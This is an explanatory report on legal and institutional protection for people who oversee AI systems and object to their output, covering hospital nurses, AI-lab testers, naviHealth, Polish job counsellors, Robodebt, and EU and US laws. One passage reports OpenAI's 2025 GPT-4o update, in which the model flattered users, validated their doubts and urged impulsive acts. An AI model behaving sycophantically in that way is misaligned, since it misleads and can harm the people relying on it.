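# Legal and institutional protection for people who oversee AI systems and challenge them

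## Who oversees AI systems and what they risk by objecting

An overseer of an AI system is someone whose job includes checking the system's behaviour or output. Some overseers work for a developer, the organisation that builds the system. They might test a language model before its public release or investigate what it did afterwards. Others work for a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital using software to predict which patients will deteriorate or a benefits agency using it to flag suspicious claims. A few organisations are both developers and deployers. Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai in New York, for example, began developing their own clinical tools some years ago, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

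Laws and company policies increasingly rely on people to oversee AI systems. From January 2027, California will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed staff's independent judgement when a clinical decision support system informs treatment, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). These systems are software that gives health workers predictions or recommendations about a patient's care. A requirement like this depends on overseers objecting when the system is wrong. But objecting usually means contradicting an employer that has paid for the system, wants to use it, and sets the overseer's pay, hours and prospects. Legal and institutional protections for overseers are the statutes, contracts and internal rules that limit what the employer may do in response.

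### A nurse and a group of testers

Adam Hart, a long-serving nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and a large volume of fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American reports no discipline against Hart. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports, and does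 not supersede, its staff's judgement.

Strictly speaking, Hart defied a colleague. The software produced a flag, hospital protocol required staff to act on it, and the charge nurse told Hart to do so. Overrides will often involve defying a person who relies on the machine, and employment law matters because that person, unlike the machine, can often discipline whoever objects. It also seems to have been luck that someone with the authority to settle the matter was within earshot.

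The other case comes from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good before the launch. OpenAI had also asked in-house experts to spend time with the model, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody specifically mentioned sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of those impressions alone, but decided to launch. It began a full rollback four days after the rollout started, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it called the launch "the wrong call". The post mentions no penalty for the testers. It also doesn't report that any of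 them asked the company to stop the release, so this is a mild version of the conflict. An evaluator who says outright that a model should not be released puts the employer in a more awkward position.

Hart was a licensed nurse judging one output about one patient, and he had evidence against it. The testers judged a whole model on an impression that they could not fully put into words and that measurements contradicted. They also had no professional standard of care to appeal to. Many of the available protections depend on such a standard, or on the employer breaking a law, so they tend to suit nurses better than testers.

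### What an overseer can do, and what can follow

An override is an overseer's decision not to follow, or to reverse, an AI system's output. For example, a nurse might withhold fluids that an AI system recommended, or a caseworker might pay a claim that software marked as fraudulent. Some overseers lack the authority to do this. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts told a Senate hearing about nurses who need permission from a supervisor three floors away to set aside a recommendation, the news site MeriTalk reported. Those nurses can get an override only by escalating, which means taking the disagreement to someone with more authority in the same organisation. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position because they advised on the launch but others decided it.

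An overseer can also refuse to do the work at all, as when an engineer will not sign a safety assessment that she believes is false. In practice, the line between refusing and overriding is blurry. When Hart overrode the alert, he also refused an order, which an unsympathetic manager could have written up as insubordination.

Finally, an overseer can report outside the organisation, to a regulator, a journalist or the public. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through work, whether internally, to an authority or to the public, so an escalation may also count as whistleblowing, depending on the statute. Some whistleblower laws give less protection, or none, to duty speech, meaning a report that a worker makes as part of their ordinary job. This can leave evaluators with little or no protection, because their ordinary job is to report faults.

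Whether a conversation counts as internal or external to an organisation is not always obvious. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside group that was investigating a security incident with OpenAI's cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had faulted the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

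The mildest response to an objection is for the employer to overrule it and carry on. Objecting can also hurt the overseer less visibly, through performance measures. If a manager tracks how often staff accept the software's recommendations and treats a low rate as poor work, the overseer's rating drops, and then perhaps their bonus or choice of shifts suffers, without anyone having to mention the objection.

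Among the consequences of objecting, dismissal most often reaches a court. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in California, alleging that his supervisor fired him for pressing for safety measures on the chatbot Grok, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the companies he sued did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

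An overseer can be blamed for an outcome even without objecting. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, California assemblymember Liz Ortega described health workers as being in a double bind, because they take the blame if they follow a machine that turns out to be wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. Blame can also come from people other than the employer, and a rule against dismissal does not protect the overseer from that. A patient may sue, a licensing board may open an inquiry, and a developer may argue in its own defence that the nurse should have caught the error.

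### Overruling and retaliation

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, discipline or other harm that an employer imposes on a worker because of an act the law protects. The legal term for such an act is "protected activity", and for an overseer it would be the override, refusal or report. A retaliation claim therefore requires protected activity, harm, and a causal link between them.

Protected activity usually covers fewer concerns than an overseer might reasonably have. In his lawsuit, Kim alleges that Grok was dangerous and also that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers probably framed the case this way because a complaint about illegality fits existing law more easily than one about danger. An evaluator who believes that a model is unsafe, but works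 where no law forbids releasing it, may have trouble showing that the objection was protected activity.

Overruling an overseer does the overseer no harm in the legal sense. OpenAI overruled testers who, the company later admitted, had noticed a real problem, but their employment apparently did not suffer. An employer may lawfully disagree with its overseers, and if it is wrong, it may have to answer to customers or patients, but it has not wronged the overseer. There are decent reasons for leaving employers this freedom. Overseers also make mistakes and disagree with one another, and a company that withheld every release that made some tester uneasy would release very little.

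Conversely, a person can be punished for an objection that succeeds. For example, a hospital might take a nurse's advice and withhold the fluids, then give her a formal warning for arguing with the charge nurse.

Protecting an overseer's job and giving weight to the overseer's judgement require separate rules. Job-protection rules restrict what an employer may do to a person, while rules about weight govern how decisions are made, for example by setting who has the last word or requiring the organisation to answer an objection in writing before it proceeds. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings even when user trials look good. That promise covers only the launch decision and does not make testers' jobs more secure.

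California's legislature passed separate bills on independent professional judgement and on protection for health workers who override an AI system. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first and vetoed the second, AB 2575 (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). Azra Bihorac drew the same distinction in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), noting that clinicians keep their judgement but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. Either rule is fairly weak alone. A nurse with formal authority over the final decision may well keep quiet without job security, and a tester who is protected from dismissal may still be unable to stop a model's release.

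Protecting the jobs of people who override AI systems is difficult because some overrides are bad. The California Hospital Association opposed the vetoed bill because, on its reading, a clinician who overrode an AI tool and harmed a patient would be shielded from remedial action. Ortega, the bill's author, answered that health workers would still have to follow the standard of care, and Capitol Weekly reported that she planned amendments clarifying that employers could discipline staff for other reasons. The two sides disagree about whether a rule can forbid punishing someone for overriding the system while still allowing punishment for doing it badly.

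At least one hospital system, UC Davis Health in California, says that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. This rule relies on nursing having standards that an outsider can apply. A similar rule would be much harder to write for an evaluator who has a feeling that something is wrong with a model.

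### At-will employment and unfair dismissal

Before any special law applies, an overseer has only the ordinary law of dismissal, and this differs sharply between the United States and Europe.

Employment is at will by default in every American state except Montana. Either side may end it at any time, without notice, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for overriding an AI system, being right about the patient does not in itself give her a legal claim. She needs an exception to the at-will rule. Some exceptions are statutes, such as discrimination and whistleblower laws. Courts in most states have added another, usually called wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which typically bars employers from dismissing workers for refusing to break the law or for carrying out a legal duty. Kim's suit includes claims for both wrongful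 discharge and retaliation.

Contracts can also override the default. Union agreements commonly allow dismissal only for just cause, and they sometimes give staff a say over the technology itself. Scientific American reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, used her union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced a chest-worn monitoring sensor. But only a small minority of US private-sector workers have a union contract.

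Under unfair dismissal law in much of Europe, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss a worker, normally the worker's ability or conduct, or the needs of the business, and usually has to follow a fair procedure. French law requires a "real and serious" cause. The German statute covers employees after six months' service, in workplaces above a small size. An American worker, by contrast, must show that the employer had a forbidden reason. An at-will employer generally owes no explanation, so a worker who suspects retaliation may have to sue before learning the stated reason. This matters in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing.

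European law does not yet give overseers a right to object. Refusing a lawful instruction can be a valid reason for dismissal, so a worker whose override looks like insubordination may lose an unfair dismissal case. New recruits and independent contractors often have no protection under unfair dismissal law, and in many countries the usual remedy is compensation rather than reinstatement. Because this law deals with dismissal, it also does little for an overseer who keeps the job but whose ratings gradually decline.

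Special protections sit on top of these defaults, and which of them could apply depends on what the overseer did.

| What the overseer does | Protection that could cover it | Where it tends to run out |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the system's output | A specific right to override; a just-cause clause in a union contract; an employer's own policy | Overrides that fall below professional standards |
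| Escalates inside the organisation | Whistleblower laws that count internal reports; company rules against retaliation | Duty speech; worries about danger where no law is broken |
| Refuses to take part | Wrongful discharge claims; stop-work authority, a worker's recognised power to halt a dangerous operation | Work that is lawful and poses no immediate physical danger |
| Reports outside | Whistleblower laws that name who may receive a report | Confidential material; recipients whom the law does not name |

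## How overseers are pressured, overruled and dismissed

Pressure on overseers short of dismissal is easier to study than dismissal, because a performance target or a requirement to give written reasons affects thousands of decisions and often leaves records. For a contested dismissal, the evidence is usually two conflicting accounts of the same conversation. Some of the best evidence comes from simple formulas that would not be called AI today, but the people checking their output were in much the same position as a nurse deciding whether to act on a sepsis alert.

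### Performance targets at naviHealth

NaviHealth is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. It manages care after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing home. In 2021 employees complained internally that more senior staff were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. STAT (2023), a health news outlet, obtained the messages and reported that several of the patients were still sick enough to need daily infusions for infections.

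The company later set an overall target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and employees who did not keep to the projections risked losing their jobs, according to STAT's summary of its investigation in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Former employees said they risked discipline for missing the target even when Medicare's coverage rules justified the extra days.

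A margin of 1% leaves very little room for judgement. In one case described by STAT's reporters Ross and Herman, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is about four hours. Since the target covered a group of stays, an employee could let one patient stay longer and make up the difference elsewhere. But if an employee were responsible for 20 patients with that same prediction, the group would have 332 predicted days and a margin of 3.3 days, so a single patient who stayed four days longer would use up all of it. After that, another patient could have extra time only if somebody else left early. A target like this doesn't forbid any particular override, but each one counts against the employee who allows it.

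UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported that a naviHealth spokesperson, Aaron Albright, said the company did not use it to make coverage decisions. Even if a person formally made every decision, these statements don't address the complaint about targets, because an employer can leave a decision to its staff and still grade them on how closely they match the software. In the 16.6-day case, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before payment was denied. A junior employee who thought the prediction was wrong would have had to argue against a doctor who relied on it.

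STAT had internal documents showing the target, but its evidence that staff were threatened with dismissal for missing it is weaker and comes mainly from former employees. Nobody appears to have published a count of the staff naviHealth disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. The target also makes it harder to find out whether the overseers were right. If staff discharge patients on roughly the predicted day because their ratings depend on it, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

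### Permission from a supervisor

Some overseers cannot override an AI system without someone else's consent. Senator Markey gives the example of nurses who must ask a supervisor three floors away. Messages from 2021 suggest that naviHealth employees were in a similar position after UnitedHealth bought the company. According to KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, which retells earlier reporting, employees objected that patients were not ready to go home, and their new managers told them that these were no longer really their decisions.

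A permission rule has a reasonable purpose, since a second opinion can catch a bad override before it hurts a patient. But asking for permission takes time, which matters a great deal in Hart's emergency department. It also affects a nurse's reputation, because she has to telephone someone only when she disagrees with the software, and if she disagrees often she becomes known for asking. A refused request would usually give her no retaliation claim.

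It is hard to tell how common such rules are. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among those whose employers used software to score how much care patients needed, about two-thirds said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the figure is a poor estimate for nurses in general. It also measures only disagreement with the software, and a nurse who disagrees with a score may be free to correct it without being penalized.

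### Why Polish job counsellors rarely changed a result

Poland is unusual in having a nationwide count of overrides. From 2014 to 2019 its job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, with different access to training, subsidised work and other help. Of the tool's 24 questions, the software answered eight from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried points, and the total determined the profile. About a third of unemployed people landed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. The counsellor could change the result and was the only safeguard in the process.

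Counsellors changed 0.58% of results, or about one in 170, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. About half of the counsellors had changed at least one result. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?) that in nearly a third of job centres nobody changed any result during the first half-year. They think changes probably became more common later, though the share seems to have stayed below 4%.

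The low figure could mean that counsellors were afraid to disagree, that they had no time to, or that they thought the tool was right.

A counsellor who changed the software's result had to type a justification, and a warning on the screen said that the system registered all changes. The ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, although it gives lack of time as the main reason for the low figure. A written reason can help an organisation find faults in its software, and it may help an overseer who later has to defend the decision. The problem in Poland was that counsellors who accepted the result didn't have to give one.

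Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. According to ministry statistics, the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Most interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. Typing a justification would have used much of that time, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions.

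The best evidence on whether Polish counsellors agreed with the results they left unchanged comes from a 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues. They drew a representative sample of 190 job centres and asked one randomly chosen counsellor from each what they did when a result seemed wrong. Of those who answered, 18% always corrected it, 40% mostly did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% mostly left it alone, and 9% never corrected it. A third therefore usually or always let stand a result they believed was mistaken, which suggests that agreement was not the only reason results went unchanged.

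But the same answers suggest that counsellors rarely thought a result was wrong. If "mostly" means about three times in four, and "mostly not" about one in four, the respondents corrected a little under 60% of the results they thought mistaken. If they changed 0.58% of all results, they would have thought only about 1% were wrong. If they changed 4%, they would have thought about 7% were wrong. This estimate is very rough because it combines a survey from 2019 with records from 2014, counts every counsellor equally regardless of caseload, and relies on people to admit that they let errors pass.

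The most likely explanation for the low figure is that most counsellors, with about five minutes per person, never formed their own view of whether the result was right. Fear probably deterred some of those who did from challenging it. The figure should not be read as confidence in the tool. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards, partly because its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance, tuning it to put fixed shares of people into each profile.

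The official count also misses unrecorded overrides, in which a counsellor influenced the result through the answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so counsellors described ticking "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. This was safer for the counsellor than changing the result openly, but worse for the unemployed person, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

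*How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same tool, argues that earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive tendency to rely too much on machines. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that also affect whether staff check the output. A law against retaliation addresses only some of these factors. It would have given a frightened counsellor some protection, but no more time to check the output.

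### Blame for disagreeing with a correct finding

Overseers who override an AI system can also expect to face negligence claims in court. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. They gave 1,334 American adults hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one case, according to Medicine@Brown (2025), the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

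The radiologist missed an abnormality in every version, and the researchers varied what the AI had done. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. Some were also told how often the AI made mistakes.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about as they would have with no AI. AZmed, which sells radiology software and so has an interest in the subject, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI.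 In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing a finding the AI caught could leave a radiologist worse off than missing it with no AI.

Participants who were given the AI's error rates were less likely to side with the patient. One rate was the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alarms that are false. If most alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one looks less careless. The other was the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI clears that do contain an abnormality. The result suggests that developers and deployers could protect overseers fairly easily by recording how often a system is wrong and making the numbers available when someone is sued.

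The experiment is limited as evidence about juries because participants read short descriptions and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. It also covers only overrides that turned out badly. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm prevents an unnecessary test, and nobody sues over it. Radiologists therefore face extra blame for overriding the AI wrongly but get little credit for doing so correctly, while following the AI into an error seems to bring no more blame than making the same error without it. A radiologist who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits has reason to follow up every alarm.

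Some of that caution would burden patients. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* cites the anxiety, discomfort and expense of follow-up tests. The article also covers a second experiment by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in which 282 participants read about a hypothetical case that the team had used before. The team tested whether the radiologist's own behaviour affects the blame, and found that changing how radiologists work with the AI could reduce it. So an overseer's exposure to blame depends partly on procedures that the hospital chooses, and a count of dismissals would not capture these effects.

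### Staff warnings about Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were right and the institution carried on anyway. From 2015 the government used automated data-matching to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any discrepancy as a possible debt, which the recipient had to disprove.

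If someone earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, averaging the income over the year assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing. The benefit payments then look like overpayments. Before the scheme, compliance officers would typically have checked with employers. The automated process removed much of that work, so officers had less chance to notice that the figure was wrong.

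In 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that the income averaging later used in the Robodebt scheme did not fit the legislation. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior people in the Department of Human Services that the scheme was producing false debts. The government kept relying on averaging until late 2019, when a legal challenge had made its position untenable. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

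Most of the harm fell on the hundreds of thousands of people whom the government pursued for money that many did not owe. Job security alone would not have made Taylor's warning effective, because no rule required anyone to suspend the scheme, or even to respond to the substance of her warning, before sending more debt notices. The lawyers' warnings had no more effect than hers, although the lawyers had more formal authority.

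### Contested dismissals at technology companies

The best-known cases at technology companies involve people who lost their jobs after criticising a system or the company's handling of it. The facts are mostly in dispute.

Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to an internal group of colleagues. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of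 Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work and had not met the company's bar for publication.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He had earlier sent board members a memo criticising the company's protection against theft by foreign states. He says OpenAI formally warned him over the memo and told him, when it fired him, that the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI said the concerns he raised internally and with the board did not lead to his departure.

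No court has decided which account is right in either case. It is also still unclear which account is right in the 2026 disputes over Devin Kim at xAI and over Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues at OpenAI.

In both OpenAI disputes, the company cited the handling of confidential information as its reason. That may have been a pretext, since almost anyone who works on safety will at some point discuss something sensitive with an outsider. People who have lost faith in the company's own channels may also be more likely to share what they shouldn't, and both explanations could apply to the same person. To judge whether the reason was a pretext, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material but hadn't criticised the company, and companies rarely publish that.

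Gebru wrote a critical paper, Aschenbrenner complained about security, and Kim says that he pressed for safety measures. None of them lost a job for reversing a particular output, the kind of decision a nurse or a caseworker might make. Their cases are better evidence about escalation and outside contact than about everyday decisions to disagree with a machine.

### The missing count

No public register lists overseers whose employers punished them for overriding an AI system. Court records would miss most of them, because many people never sue and many of those who do settle privately. Some former employees have also signed agreements not to criticise the company they worked for. Overseers who are given a lower performance rating or worse shifts are unlikely to consult a lawyer.

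The cases that become public are not representative. They favour people with a professional reputation and a famous employer, since a journalist is more likely to take a call from an OpenAI researcher than from a benefits clerk, so a lot of retaliation stays hidden. Overrides that managers accept without fuss also tend to go unreported. Hart's refusal to give fluids became known although no reported discipline followed, but there may be thousands of similar decisions each week that nobody hears about. Without a count of those, the chance that an override leads to punishment is unknown, and it could be quite high in some workplaces and close to zero in others.

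An employer could compare its records of overrides with appraisals, pay and departures to see whether staff who more often disagree with a system fare worse at work. The Polish software already recorded every changed result and who had changed it, and hospitals often log when staff dismiss an alert. A fair comparison would also have to account for how often the overrides were correct. No employer seems to have published such a comparison.

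## The right to override an AI system without being punished

Lawmakers have been readier to give overseers authority over AI systems than to protect them for using it.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the laws. A nurse on a surgical ward receives an alert from software that predicts sepsis. She examines the patient, attributes his fast pulse to pain after the operation, and decides not to start the treatment the alert recommends. Her judgment is honest but wrong, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. The hospital dismisses her. Whether another careful nurse would have made the same decision, or this one skipped a blood pressure reading that any careful nurse would have taken, matters a great deal under some of the laws and hardly at all under others.

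### Authority without job protection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and software that helps decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, generally to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

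Neither article restricts dismissal. Once the duties apply, a nurse in Europe could complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but a penalty against the hospital would not give her back her job. To get it back, she would need to use national law on unfair dismissal, and Article 26(2) would help with part of her case. Because the hospital had a legal duty to give her authority to override the software, it could not easily call the override insubordination. It could still argue that she used that authority badly and dismiss her for poor performance. She might reply that the hospital never trained her on how often the software is right, so the error was partly the hospital's. No court has ruled on arguments like these, because the duties are not yet in force.

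Article 26 of the EU AI Act concerns deployers, so it gives no authority to testers at a developer such as OpenAI. Article 87 extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but overriding an AI system does not in itself count as reporting a breach.

California's AB 1979, the law on clinicians' independent judgement that takes effect in January 2027, has a similar gap. It requires only reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgement", in the words of the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). The association was neutral on the bill as amended but opposed the separate bill on retaliation.

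Licensing boards enforce AB 1979. As Sheppard explains, the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians' violations, and a board may seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence. Such an injunction is a suitable remedy against a clinic that lets software diagnose patients unsupervised. It would probably not help a nurse whose hospital dismisses her, since dismissing her does not amount to practising nursing without a licence.

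Her best claim would probably be wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. She would argue that AB 1979 establishes a policy of letting clinicians decide for themselves, and that firing a clinician for doing so undermines that policy. The hospital would answer that it only had to take reasonable steps, that it did so by training its staff and adopting a written policy, and that it fired her for harming a patient. It could add that legislators passed a separate bill on retaliation, which they would hardly have needed if AB 1979 already covered it. Her argument is reasonable, but AB 1979 contains no express job protection, so a judge would have to infer one.

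Another new California law, SB 947, may help overseers whose employers monitor them with software. From July 2027, employers cannot discipline or dismiss someone based only on software output, according to Holland & Knight. A human must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's review. If a hospital used software to rank nurses by how often they rejected alerts, a poor ranking would not be enough to dismiss one. But the nurse in the example left a patient record that a manager could use as the other evidence, so SB 947 would give her little protection.

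### Protection for people who oversee platform work

The EU explicitly protects one group of overseers from punishment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under Article 10(2), these companies must have enough people to oversee the decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override them. The overseers "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

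An overseer under the directive might be an office employee who reviews the software's recommendation to suspend a courier for fraud. Such reviews should be common, because Article 10(5) requires a human to make every decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive does not cover the nurse on the surgical ward or a caseworker at a benefits agency, because their employers are not platforms.

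The reviewer could make the same kind of mistake as the nurse if she believes the courier's explanation and reverses the suspension, but he turns out to have been renting his account to someone else. Article 10(2) does not require an override to be correct, or even reasonable. Read broadly, it stops the platform from punishing her for any decision within her role, but that reading would also protect a reviewer who reinstated every courier without opening the file. The same paragraph requires overseers to be competent, so a platform could argue that it must be free to remove an incompetent one. A court would probably protect an honest, isolated mistake and allow dismissal for persistent carelessness, though the paragraph does not define the boundary between the two.

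The directive gives couriers and drivers better remedies than it gives the people who review their accounts. A courier who suspects that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive can demand written reasons. If he then establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. These rules, and the right to compensation, apply to "persons performing platform work", which an office-based reviewer ordinarily is not. She benefits from Article 21, under which courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in any case about the directive. National data protection authorities can also enforce Article 10, but only on data protection matters, and a reviewer's dismissal is probably not one.

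Platforms must also give workers a contact person to discuss automated decisions with. Article 11 requires contact persons to have the same competence, training and authority as overseers but doesn't protect them from dismissal. If a platform assigned the two jobs to different teams, it might leave unprotected the people who hear most of the complaints.

A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to pass this one into theirs. Until a state does so, a reviewer at a private platform generally cannot rely on Article 10(2) against her employer, although she may have a claim for damages against the state. The protection will depend largely on what each country adds. Article 26 lets states adopt rules that are better for platform workers, and nothing in the directive prevents them from extending to overseers the rule on burden of proof that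 protects couriers.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. The request creates no rights, and EU law does not yet put a duty like the one in Article 10(2) on ordinary employers.

### Two American bills for health workers

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Congress in October 2025. California's AB 2575 got much further, passing the legislature before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Both bills concern health care only, so neither would protect a benefits caseworker or an evaluator at an AI developer.

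The federal bill covers licensed, registered or certified health professionals, including those who are not employees, such as doctors who only have permission to admit patients to a hospital. It also covers people who decide for an insurer whether to pay for care, which would include many of the staff at a company like naviHealth. The enrolled text of AB 2575, the final version sent to the governor, covered workers "providing direct patient care", which leaves out staff who review claims from an office.

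The bills also differ in which software they cover. The federal bill covers algorithms derived from either clinical guidelines or training data, so it would include a fixed points score. AB 2575 applied to AI systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A hospital could have argued that the bill did not cover a simple points score, like the Polish profiling tool, because such a score involves no inference.

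The federal bill defines an override as any decision contrary to the system's output. A professional may override the system whenever she judges, at the time and within her scope of practice, that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. AB 2575 did not define an override, but it went further than the federal bill by protecting workers who relied on the software as well as those who rejected it. Protecting only overrides would have addressed half of Ortega's complaint, which was that health workers risk punishment whether they follow the software or reject it.

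The bills differ in how they treat a worker who asks for permission to override. The federal bill would protect anyone working for the organisation who sought its help with a concern about clinical AI, including a hospital's computer technician, who has no right to override anything. An earlier version of AB 2575 covered a worker's request to override, but legislators removed those words in April 2026. Under the final text, a nurse who asked her supervisor for permission, was refused, and then received a warning for being difficult would have had no claim, because she never overrode the output.

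The federal bill would forbid a long list of punishments, including dismissal, demotion, retaliatory investigations, more burdensome schedules, poor performance reviews, and lost opportunities for training or remote work. AB 2575 would only have forbidden employers to "retaliate or discriminate", leaving the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workers' complaints, to decide whether worse shifts, for example, counted as retaliation.

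The federal bill would require a hospital to have a policy against sharing data on how often a particular professional, or an identifiable small group, follows or rejects the software. Staff could still tell a patient about a decision, and either side could use the data in a legal case. Such a policy would make it harder to hold individuals to a target like naviHealth's. But the bill does not define "sharing", so the policy might not stop a manager from looking up the figures herself. The rule might also obstruct research into retaliation, because an employer would have to combine override records with appraisals to compare them.

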